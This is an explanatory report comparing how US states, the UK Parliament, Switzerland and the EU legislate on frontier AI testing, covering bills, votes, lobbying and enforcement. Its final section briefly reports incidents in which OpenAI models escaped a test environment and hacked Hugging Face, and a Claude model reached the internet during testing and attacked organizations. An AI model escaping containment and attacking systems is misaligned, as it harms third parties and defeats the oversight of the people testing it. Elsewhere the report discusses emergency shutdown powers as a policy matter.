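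A deal would be possible with different numbers, and the three Democrats and three Republicans behind the House draft evidently thought they had found one. Few colleagues supported them at first. Tech Times reported that House Democratic opposition came within hours of the draft's release. In WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026), Trahan defended her work against critics in her own party. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries later showed some support by citing her work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, but he did not promise votes for the bill. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, so a strong enough standard might win her over.

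After the elections, both sides had a reason to wait. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, noted in November that members of the new Congress wanted strict AI rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto. Londono saw this as an opportunity for lighter regulation. The opportunity exists only if supporters of strict rules prefer a light federal law to the state laws they already have. On December 4, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described Democrats' plans to go further on AI. Any bill that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished dies when its term ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

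### Massachusetts's independent evaluations

A federal deal could prevent state laws like the Massachusetts provision. Trahan's draft would probably have blocked it for three years in her own state, since the draft treats similar frontier laws as rules on development. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that the provision's main sponsor, state senator Barry Finegold, agrees that AI regulation should be a federal priority but thinks states should act in the meantime.

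An earlier, separate bill on frontier models went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee in October 2025. FastDemocracy's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) lists no vote in either chamber. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported that senators instead put AI rules into a $575.4 million economic development package in July 2026.

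The evaluation rules come from an amendment by Senator Michael Rush, printed as Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). They set up three layers of checking for large frontier developers:

- Risk reports. At least every 180 days, a developer would publish its assessment of the catastrophic risks from its released models and from any much stronger models it uses internally. The evidence would have to let "a reasonable person" reach a similar conclusion.
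- Compliance audits. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer followed the law's other safety and disclosure requirements. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
- Independent evaluations. At least every 120 days, one or more outside evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's models. They would also judge whether the models could automate AI research in ways that increased the danger.

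The third layer goes further than the Illinois law. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its safety framework even if the framework is poor. Under the Massachusetts text, evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would say whether they disagreed with the developer's risk report and publish a version of their findings within 30 days of delivering them.

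Evaluators could not depend on the developer financially or let it control their conclusions. The developer could pay them market rates but could not tie payment to the result. Evaluators would still face some pressure because they may want the developer to hire them again. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the state attorney general to set qualification standards and, if legislators provide money, to arrange other funding. Developers could also impose security rules, such as making evaluators read documents on the developer's premises.

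The amendment does not let the evaluators or the state block a release, so it is a modest testing requirement, though its minimum of three evaluations a year is demanding.

Anthropic supported the Massachusetts proposal, while Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and Finegold in August, urging them to copy Illinois's yearly audits instead. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the proposal as potentially the strictest state safeguards in the country. OpenAI accepted audits but wanted similar rules everywhere, which was consistent with its support for the FRONTIER Act. However, copying Illinois would remove the outside tests of the models themselves.

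The House passed its version of the economic package 148–2 on July 8, without any frontier-model rules. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* proposed such rules, but the final House text did not include them. The Senate then replaced the whole House text with its own and passed it on July 24. The 148 representatives were voting on a large economic package, so their votes do not show that they opposed independent evaluations.

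The chambers sent their two versions to a conference committee of three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives on July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The committee can keep the Senate's rules, weaken them or drop them before both chambers vote on the final text.

Putting the AI rules into a large package moved them past the stage where the earlier bill had stalled, and legislators who want the economic measures may accept AI rules that they would not have passed separately. But a dispute over another part of the package can now block them. The package contains housing reforms, and the Senate version includes a controversial change to a voter-approved tax rebate law. The conferees can also remove the evaluations in private, without either chamber voting separately on them.

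In earlier sessions, July 31 was the usual deadline for such votes. New rules let legislators hold formal sessions on conference bills later in the year (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). Even with the extra time, the conferees had not reached an agreement by December 3. House budget chief Aaron Michlewitz, one of the conferees, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, but his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

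The session ends on January 5, 2027, and the bill cannot carry over to the next one. The amendment's audit and evaluation duties were due to start as early as January 1, so the conferees may need to change that date even if they keep everything else. If they do not finish in time, Finegold will have to file a new bill.

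## Party discipline and government advice in the British and Swiss parliaments

In the British Parliament, supporters of new duties on AI developers can often get a vote, but the government nearly always wins in the end. In 2025 the House of Lords voted five times for amendments meant to make developers disclose the copyrighted work they train on, and the House of Commons overturned each vote. Swiss legislators are freer to vote against their government, which advises them in writing on each proposal.

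### How the whips and the two Houses work

Whips are the members of Parliament who organize a party's votes, and their instructions are also called whips. Each week they send colleagues a notice of the coming votes, with the most important ones underlined three times. A minister who defies the whip normally has to resign. Other MPs may miss promotion or be suspended from the parliamentary party, which is known as "losing the whip". Labour suspended seven MPs in July 2024 for supporting an opposition amendment on child benefits, and four more a year later after repeated rebellions.

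A few rebels don't change the result of a vote when the government has a large majority. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026), a page on the vote-tracking website Ayes and Noes, lists 405 Labour MPs in November 2026. Sinn Féin's seven MPs do not take their seats, and the Speaker and three deputies do not vote. That leaves about 404 Labour votes against about 235 others. If every other party opposed the government, about 85 Labour MPs would have to join them to defeat it (404 − 85 = 319, and 235 + 85 = 320).

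Whips have less influence in the Lords. Most members sit for life, so they never need their party to nominate them again. No party has a majority, and the crossbenchers, who belong to no party, have no whip. Governments therefore often lose votes there.

Both Houses must agree on a bill's text before it becomes law. When the Commons rejects a Lords amendment, the Lords can give way, propose something different or insist on the original. Parliamentarians call this exchange "ping-pong". If the Lords insist on an amendment and the Commons rejects it again without offering an alternative, known as double insistence, the whole bill falls.

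The Lords usually yield before that happens. They are unelected, and most of them accept that the elected House should have the last word. By convention they do not block bills that carry out the governing party's election promises. If a bill failed, they would also lose any parts of it that they support. The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year. The Acts do not cover bills that start in the Lords, but a government that loses one can introduce it again in the Commons.

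The Commons can also reject a Lords amendment on the grounds that it would cost public money, which is known as claiming financial privilege. By convention, the Lords then do not insist on the amendment, although they can send back a different one.

### The testing law that ministers never introduced

Ministers could have used the same party discipline to pass a testing law if they had wanted one. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's plans, repeated the manifesto's aim of binding rules but announced no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that legislation in the coming year would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the government's AI testing institute more independent of ministers.

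Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government then delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules. By June, ministers were planning a wider bill that would come at least a year later and also cover copyright. That bill had not appeared by October 2026.

Ministers never published a text of this law, so no MP voted against it and no committee held it back. Nobody could amend it or say exactly what it would have required. Labour's majority would probably have passed a bill that ministers agreed on, since the proposal was in the manifesto and was meant to regulate only a few companies. The Lords would also have had little reason to resist it.

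Without a law, the institute's early access to models depends on negotiation. On October 12, 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that ministers had spent several weeks talking to developers and the US government to keep that access. He also said the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology. That is a good argument for the law his party had shelved, although a British law would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that refused to cooperate.

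With no government bill to amend, legislators who wanted duties on AI developers tried to add them to bills on other subjects.

### The Data (Use and Access) Bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill of 2025 dealt mainly with how businesses and public services share information. Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, used it to address a complaint from writers, musicians and publishers that AI companies were training models on their work without permission. The complainants said they could not enforce their rights because the companies did not reveal which works they had used.

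Kidron's amendments were modest requirements, but they concerned disclosure of training material and not safety tests.

The Lords first added rules on copyright and disclosure in January. A Commons committee, where the government had a majority, removed them. When the full Commons debated the bill on May 7, the government proposed a milder clause requiring ministers to report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development, according to Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring service. Kidron tried again five days later, and the two Houses sent the bill back and forth for a month.

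| Lords vote in 2025 | What the Lords wanted | For–against | Response of the Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28 | Copyright and disclosure rules for AI developers | 145–126 | Removed in committee |
| May 12 | A duty on ministers to make disclosure rules | 272–125 | Rejected, 297–168 |
| May 19 | A revised version of that duty | 287–118 | Rejected, 195–124 |
| June 2 | A draft bill on disclosure | 242–116 | Rejected the next day |
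| June 4 | The same draft bill | 221–116 | Replaced with reporting duties |

Kidron changed her text between rounds partly because the Commons twice claimed financial privilege. By June she was asking for much less, and the text in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) placed no direct duty on AI companies. It would have required ministers, within three months of publishing their report, to make a statement on copyright infringement and publish a draft bill. The draft would have had to make companies tell copyright owners which of their works they had used, how they had obtained them and who had supplied them. Committees of both Houses would have examined the draft, but neither House would have had to pass it.

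The votes on June 2 show why the government kept losing in the Lords:

| Group | For Kidron's amendment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 95 | 1 |
| Crossbenchers | 57 | 4 |
| Liberal Democrats | 57 | 0 |
| Labour | 7 | 110 |
| Bishops and others | 26 | 1 |

Labour's discipline was strong even here, with 94% of its voting peers supporting the government, but it had too few peers to win. If all seven Labour rebels had voted with the government, Kidron would still have won by 235 to 123.

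#### The government's case

Margaret Jones, the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, set out the government's case in a June 4 debate republished by the website Parallel Parliament. She argued that ministers "cannot, should not and must not prejudge" a consultation that had drawn 11,500 responses. She said they would finish analyzing the responses, publish their proposals and then legislate. She added that a draft bill might even delay the reforms peers wanted.

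The point about the consultation was fair, because Kidron's amendment specified what the draft had to contain as well as setting a deadline. The warning about delay was weaker, since the government had not committed to a date for a bill of its own. Kidron replied that inaction was not neutral while companies went on using creators' work, and that ministers had no plan to stop this in the meantime.

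Jones also warned peers that they might bring down the whole bill. She said the bill would help bereaved parents preserve data, create offenses for intimate deepfakes and save the health service 140,000 hours a year. Kidron answered that the Lords had never before insisted on any of these amendments, so only the Commons could cause a double insistence. Simon Russell, another crossbencher, pointed out that 14 bills that started in the Lords since 1997 had gone back and forth between the Houses at least three times.

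Kidron was right about the procedure, but she weakened her position by promising in the same speech to accept whatever the government chose next. The promise may have reassured peers who feared a constitutional crisis, but ministers now knew they could refuse once more without losing the bill.

Support for her was already falling, from 287 votes on May 19 to 221 on June 4, while the government's vote barely moved. Ministers therefore had good reason to expect that if they waited, the Lords would give way.

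Russell suggested another reason for the government's refusal. He quoted a February speech in which US Vice President JD Vance warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Jones did not give this as a reason, but it would help explain why ministers resisted a request for only a draft bill.

#### The reporting duties that remained

The Commons replaced Kidron's clause with reporting duties, and the Lords accepted this on June 11. The bill became law on June 19. Ministers had to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted works within nine months, three months sooner than they had first proposed. They also had to give Parliament a progress statement after six months if they had not finished. The report had to cover AI systems developed abroad and ways of enforcing any new rules, possibly through a regulator.

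All of these duties fell on the government. The Lords had won an earlier deadline and a broader report, but no AI company had to disclose anything new. Kidron had the backing of the creative industries, which she valued at £126 billion and which employed 2.4 million people. Supporters of safety testing would struggle to win the backing of such a large economic interest, so they would be unlikely to do better by the same method.

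### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In 2026 supporters of AI regulation turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates rules from 2018 that require providers of essential services, such as energy and health care, to protect their computer systems. It also brings data centers under those rules. Organizations would have to notify the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72.

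At committee stage in February, an MP proposed amendments on reporting incidents involving AI. The minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give one source of risk undue priority, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. He said the government was already dealing with AI risks through the AI Security Institute and other means, and the MP withdrew the amendment.

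The minister had a point, because a hospital needs to report a failure whatever caused it. But AI systems can fail in unfamiliar ways, and a general report may not contain what specialists need to understand those failures. Another amendment, printed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have dealt with this problem. It would have required the national cyber incident team to share the technical details with the AI Security Institute within 72 hours of judging that machine learning had played a material part in an incident. Companies would not have had to report anything more.

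#### Alex Sobel's emergency powers

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much stronger clause, set out in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), which would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centers, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The powers would have applied only if an AI system contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the proposal.

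The shutdown power took the clause well beyond testing, but the clause also contained milder duties. Data centers would have had to hold regular emergency drills. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and fix its cause before reopening. Ministers would have had to tell Parliament within seven days why they had used the power, and operators could have challenged them in the High Court.

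Eleven MPs from several parties sponsored the clause with Sobel. Two were Conservatives and seven were Labour, including three (John McDonnell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman) who had previously lost the whip for rebelling on other subjects. Defeating the government would have required about 85 Labour rebels, far more than the number who sponsored the clause.

Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered Sobel in the Commons on June 16. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he thanked Sobel for the clause and said the bill already gave ministers a suitable power. If a threat to a regulated organization's systems endangered national security, ministers could give it orders, such as to isolate an AI model and stop using it.

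Under the bill, ministers could order a power company to stop using a dangerous model. That power would help less if the danger came from the model's developer, which the bill did not clearly regulate. Ministers could order one user after another to stop, but Sobel's clause would have let them switch off the system itself if it ran in a British data center. Neither approach would easily stop a model running abroad.

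Sobel then asked for a meeting, and Narayan said he would be "delighted". MPs did not vote on the clause. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, accepted a similar offer minutes later. She said she did not want to push her own amendments to a vote if the minister would work with her on them.

An MP in the governing party has good reasons to settle for a promised meeting with the minister instead of a vote. A vote would almost certainly end in defeat, would publicly set the MP against colleagues and might end the conversation with the minister. Without a vote, however, nobody learns how many MPs support the proposal, and the promise of a meeting obliges the minister to do very little.

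Time was not the obstacle, as it often is in American legislatures. Julia Lopez, the Conservative spokesperson, remarked that the minister was hurrying with three hours of debating time left. MPs did vote on three other amendments that afternoon, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records:

| Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
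| A register of states that threaten British cyber security | 151 | 258 |
| A ban on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

No Labour MP voted for the first of these. Sobel voted against it with the government, a few minutes after Narayan agreed to meet him.

#### From the Lords to the government's own amendment

Peers took up the subject over the summer. Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulated. She said this was to find out whether the bill already covered chatbots and large language models, the systems behind them. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a new version of Sobel's clause. Both proposals are in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

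Clement-Jones's version corrected a weakness in Sobel's original, which had placed duties only on data center operators, who may know little about the models their customers run. The new version also covered anyone who made an AI system available to a large number of people in Britain or to essential services. These providers would have had to install the means to carry out a shutdown and practice using them. Anyone who failed to comply could have faced up to two years in prison.

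By early September peers were publicly calling for such a "kill switch", as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government's position then began to change. In his October 12 statement, Narayan said ministers were considering how the bill could address cyberattacks that use AI and loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction. He mentioned reporting near misses and studying AI incidents so that others could learn from them. This was close to what ministers had rejected in February and June.

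A week later the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend.

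Critics thought the new power was much broader than that. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If this reading is right, the government was asking for more than Sobel's supporters could have won from it in June. But the power would not itself require any tests, and a later minister might never use it, or might use it only after an accident.

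The government also made a concession on an amendment it had defeated in June, the limit on sharing information with countries that do not guarantee fair trials. Narayan had said at the time that he agreed with its aim. In October the government proposed to share such information only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. So an amendment that loses a vote can still influence the final text if ministers come to want something similar.

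It is hard to tell what changed ministers' minds about AI. Peers had kept raising the subject, but public concern about AI had also grown, and Narayan cited rapid advances in the technology. Ministers did not adopt the shutdown power that peers had asked for, so pressure from the Lords can explain only part of the change. The Commons was considering the Lords' amendments by November 24, eight days after a Lords committee complained that the bill fell short, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

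### Swiss motions and the government's advice

Swiss legislators can use a motion to do what Kidron attempted in June 2025, which was to make the government draft a law. A motion orders the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, to prepare a bill or take some other measure. It normally passes through these steps:

1. A member or committee submits the motion in one of the two chambers, the National Council or the Council of States.
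2. The Federal Council publishes a written opinion and recommends that the chambers accept or reject it.
3. The first chamber votes. If it rejects the motion, the motion is dead.
4. The second chamber can accept, reject or amend it.
5. If the second chamber amends it, the first must either accept the new text or reject the motion for good.

Unlike a British government, the Federal Council cannot rely on a loyal majority. It often loses votes in parliament, even though its members come from the four largest parties, which won 160 of the National Council's 200 seats in 2023. Under the constitution, members of parliament vote without instructions, and although party groups agree on positions, they have weaker means of enforcing them than British parties do. Parliament also cannot remove the Federal Council through a vote of no confidence, so members can oppose a government proposal without putting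 the government at risk.

The government's advice matters for other reasons. Most Swiss legislators have another job and only a small staff, while the Federal Council can draw on the whole civil service. The Council will also have to write the law if the motion passes. A recommendation to reject gives undecided members a respectable reason to vote no, especially if the government says existing law is enough or it is already working on the problem.

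In May 2025 the Swiss National Council rejected a motion to regulate deepfakes, as the Federal Council had advised. Three months earlier, the Federal Council had decided to adapt Swiss law sector by sector, without a general AI act, and to have a draft ready by the end of 2026. Members who agreed with that plan had little reason to support a separate measure.

The other motion, from Petra Gössi of the center-right Liberals, called for better protection of copyrighted work against use by AI companies. The Federal Council recommended accepting it. The Council of States passed it in March 2025 and later accepted the National Council's amended version. Swiss legislators thus obtained an order for a draft law on much the same subject as Kidron's amendment, which British peers had been unable to do.

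In both cases Parliament followed the government's advice, but two motions cannot show how much that advice mattered. The copyright motion may have been more popular anyway, and the Federal Council may have supported it partly because it expected the motion to pass. Neither motion concerned safety testing.

After a motion passes, the Federal Council must write a bill and consult on it, and both chambers must then approve the text. Opponents can force a referendum on the law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. In Tsebelis's terms, Switzerland has more veto players than Britain. A Swiss legislator can start work on a law that the government does not want, which a British backbencher can hardly ever do, but opponents then have more chances to stop it.

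## How the European Union narrowed and delayed its testing duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to test them, which neither Britain nor Switzerland does. France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, and the final text puts testing duties on far fewer models than the European Parliament wanted. In 2026 the EU delayed other parts of the act but left the testing duty in place.

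### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. Two bodies then have to agree on a text: the European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers represent the 27 national governments. A law usually goes through four steps:

1. The Commission publishes a proposal.
2. Parliament and the Council each adopt a position, with their own amendments.
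3. A few negotiators from both bodies settle on a common text with the Commission's help, in closed meetings called trilogues.
4. Parliament and the Council vote on the result.

Most laws need a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 governments that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block a law if they together represent more than 35% of that population.

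A trilogue works much like an American conference committee. Negotiators trade concessions across the whole text, so one side may give up part of a testing duty to win something unrelated, such as a limit on police use of facial recognition. Parliament and the Council can reject the deal but seldom do, because that would reopen everything else in it. Much of what the public knows about these talks comes from leaked documents.

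### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It banned a few uses of AI and put most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff.

Parliament added duties on models in June 2023, when it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28. The duties would have covered every foundation model, then the usual term for a model that companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models throughout development and involve independent experts. Parliament set no minimum size, so the duties would have applied to small laboratories as well as to OpenAI.

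By October the negotiators were moving toward a compromise that placed the strictest duties on the largest models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed any statutory rules for foundation models. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). Developers would have published technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, as Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported. They would not have faced sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023).

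In the paper, as quoted by TechInformed, the three governments argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself. American opponents of model regulation make the same argument for use-based rules. It works well for a hiring tool, since the employer decides how to use it, but less well for dangerous abilities, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot easily test the model for them. If developers have no duty to test, that work falls on customers who have less access and less expertise.

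The three countries needed only one more government to join them to block the law, because they contain about 47% of the EU's population, well above the required 35%. Parliament's negotiators also had reason to finish before the European elections in June 2024, since a new Parliament might have had other priorities. But the three governments wanted an AI law too, and would have been blamed if it had collapsed over this one issue. In late November, AI experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed act would look like a "historic failure".

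The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023. It split the difference by putting light duties on most general-purpose models and testing duties on the largest:

| | Parliament's position | Three-country paper | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with testing duties | All foundation models | None | Models with "systemic risk" |
| Independent experts | Involved in evaluation | Not required | Not required by the act itself |
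| Fines | Yes | None at first | Yes |

All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it 523–46 in March.

### Lobbying by Mistral, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI

Journalists and campaigners traced the three-country paper partly to two European developers, Mistral of Paris and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory drew attention to Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, argued publicly for regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

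Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied that people had misrepresented his company's position. He said that the act had begun as a product-safety law, that he supported such laws, and that duties should fall on the products people use. The governments' argument was similar, but that does not show who persuaded whom. President Emmanuel Macron had his own reasons to agree, and a few days after the deal he warned against regulating faster and more strictly than Europe's competitors.

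American developers lobbied earlier and less visibly. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI responded that policymakers had asked for an overview of its safety approach and that it supported the EU's goals.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Some members of the European Parliament then complained that Mistral's appeals to European independence had served American companies. The announcement came more than two months after negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, and it does not prove that Microsoft had shaped Mistral's position.

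### The duties that survived

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the European rules cover more models. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it. The Commission can also change the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas changing California's requires a new law.

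A developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

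These duties are modest, but the Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a released model. That power goes further than anything in California's SB 53.

The fines are much larger than California's too. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

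The 2024 act also delayed its testing rules. The duties on models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until a year later, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice and outside evaluation

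The act requires developers to evaluate their models but leaves most details of the evaluations to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society.

Outside evaluation was among the main issues. Its wording changed over eight months:

| Version | Outside evaluation before release |
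|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Independent experts should test models sufficiently, with most details left open |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Developers must obtain an outside assessment unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final code, July 2025 | Outsiders must evaluate the model, with two exceptions |

The first exception in the final code applies if a model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been fully assessed. The second applies if the developer searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

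The exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating every test for a slightly changed model would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a developer cannot hire experts if none are available. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, and it may be under pressure to release the model. Massachusetts's proposal has neither exception.

The later drafts made the commitment more definite but also spelled out how a developer could avoid it. The drafters weakened the code more clearly on discrimination. By March 2025, they had moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider.

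Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, reported in April 2025 that model developers had attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and larger meetings. The act itself gives developers a larger role, since the Commission may invite all of them to help draw up the code, while other groups "may support the process". Developers also had information about how testing works that the drafters needed. The complaint about unequal access is still fair, although the developers' access did not remove outside evaluation from the code.

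Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that campaigners had accused of trying to remove binding rules for models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Kaplan had a point about outside evaluation, which is in the code but not among the act's own duties. But the code did Meta little harm, because Meta could refuse to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in another way that it complies, as Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

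### The Digital Omnibus

Days before the final code appeared, executives from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. But on November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would pause the high-risk rules.

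The high-risk rules are separate from the rules for general-purpose models. They apply to AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They require a company to test a high-risk system before selling it. The Omnibus delayed this testing duty, but not the one for frontier models.

The Commission first proposed delaying the rules until technical standards and other compliance tools were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used in hiring, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The Council agreed its position in March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own later that month by 569 votes to 45. Their negotiators settled the text in May.

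Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Council gave its final approval on June 29. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

| Duties | Date in the 2024 act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties begin | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
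| General-purpose models: enforcement begins | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

Although the amendments narrowed and delayed some duties, they also added two bans, on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent and on those that create child sexual abuse material. They also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, stresses that legislators did not roll back any duty already in force.

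There were practical reasons for the delay. The standards that companies needed were late, and many governments were also behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for supervising AI. Without the delay, companies would have faced legal duties with no agreed ways to test their systems, and in many countries it was unclear who would check them.

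The delay deprives people who apply for jobs or loans of 16 months of protection because public bodies missed their own deadlines. Companies that prepared on time gain nothing from it. A second delay is also easier to imagine now, since fixed dates do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. Colorado's legislators also started by delaying their law and ended up with a weaker one.

The duties on models were harder to delay because they had already applied for months when the Commission made its proposal, the code gave developers a way to comply, and most of the largest developers had signed it. The high-risk rules would have affected many more companies, and few of them had anything comparable to follow.

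### Enforcement since August 2026

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, soon after serious incidents at two leading developers. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, Yicai reported.

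The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines. According to Sorainen, a Baltic law firm, it adopted procedural rules for its evaluations in July, including rules on how it gets access to models. It can require access whether or not the developer has signed the code, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute has to negotiate for it.

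Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. The article adds that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

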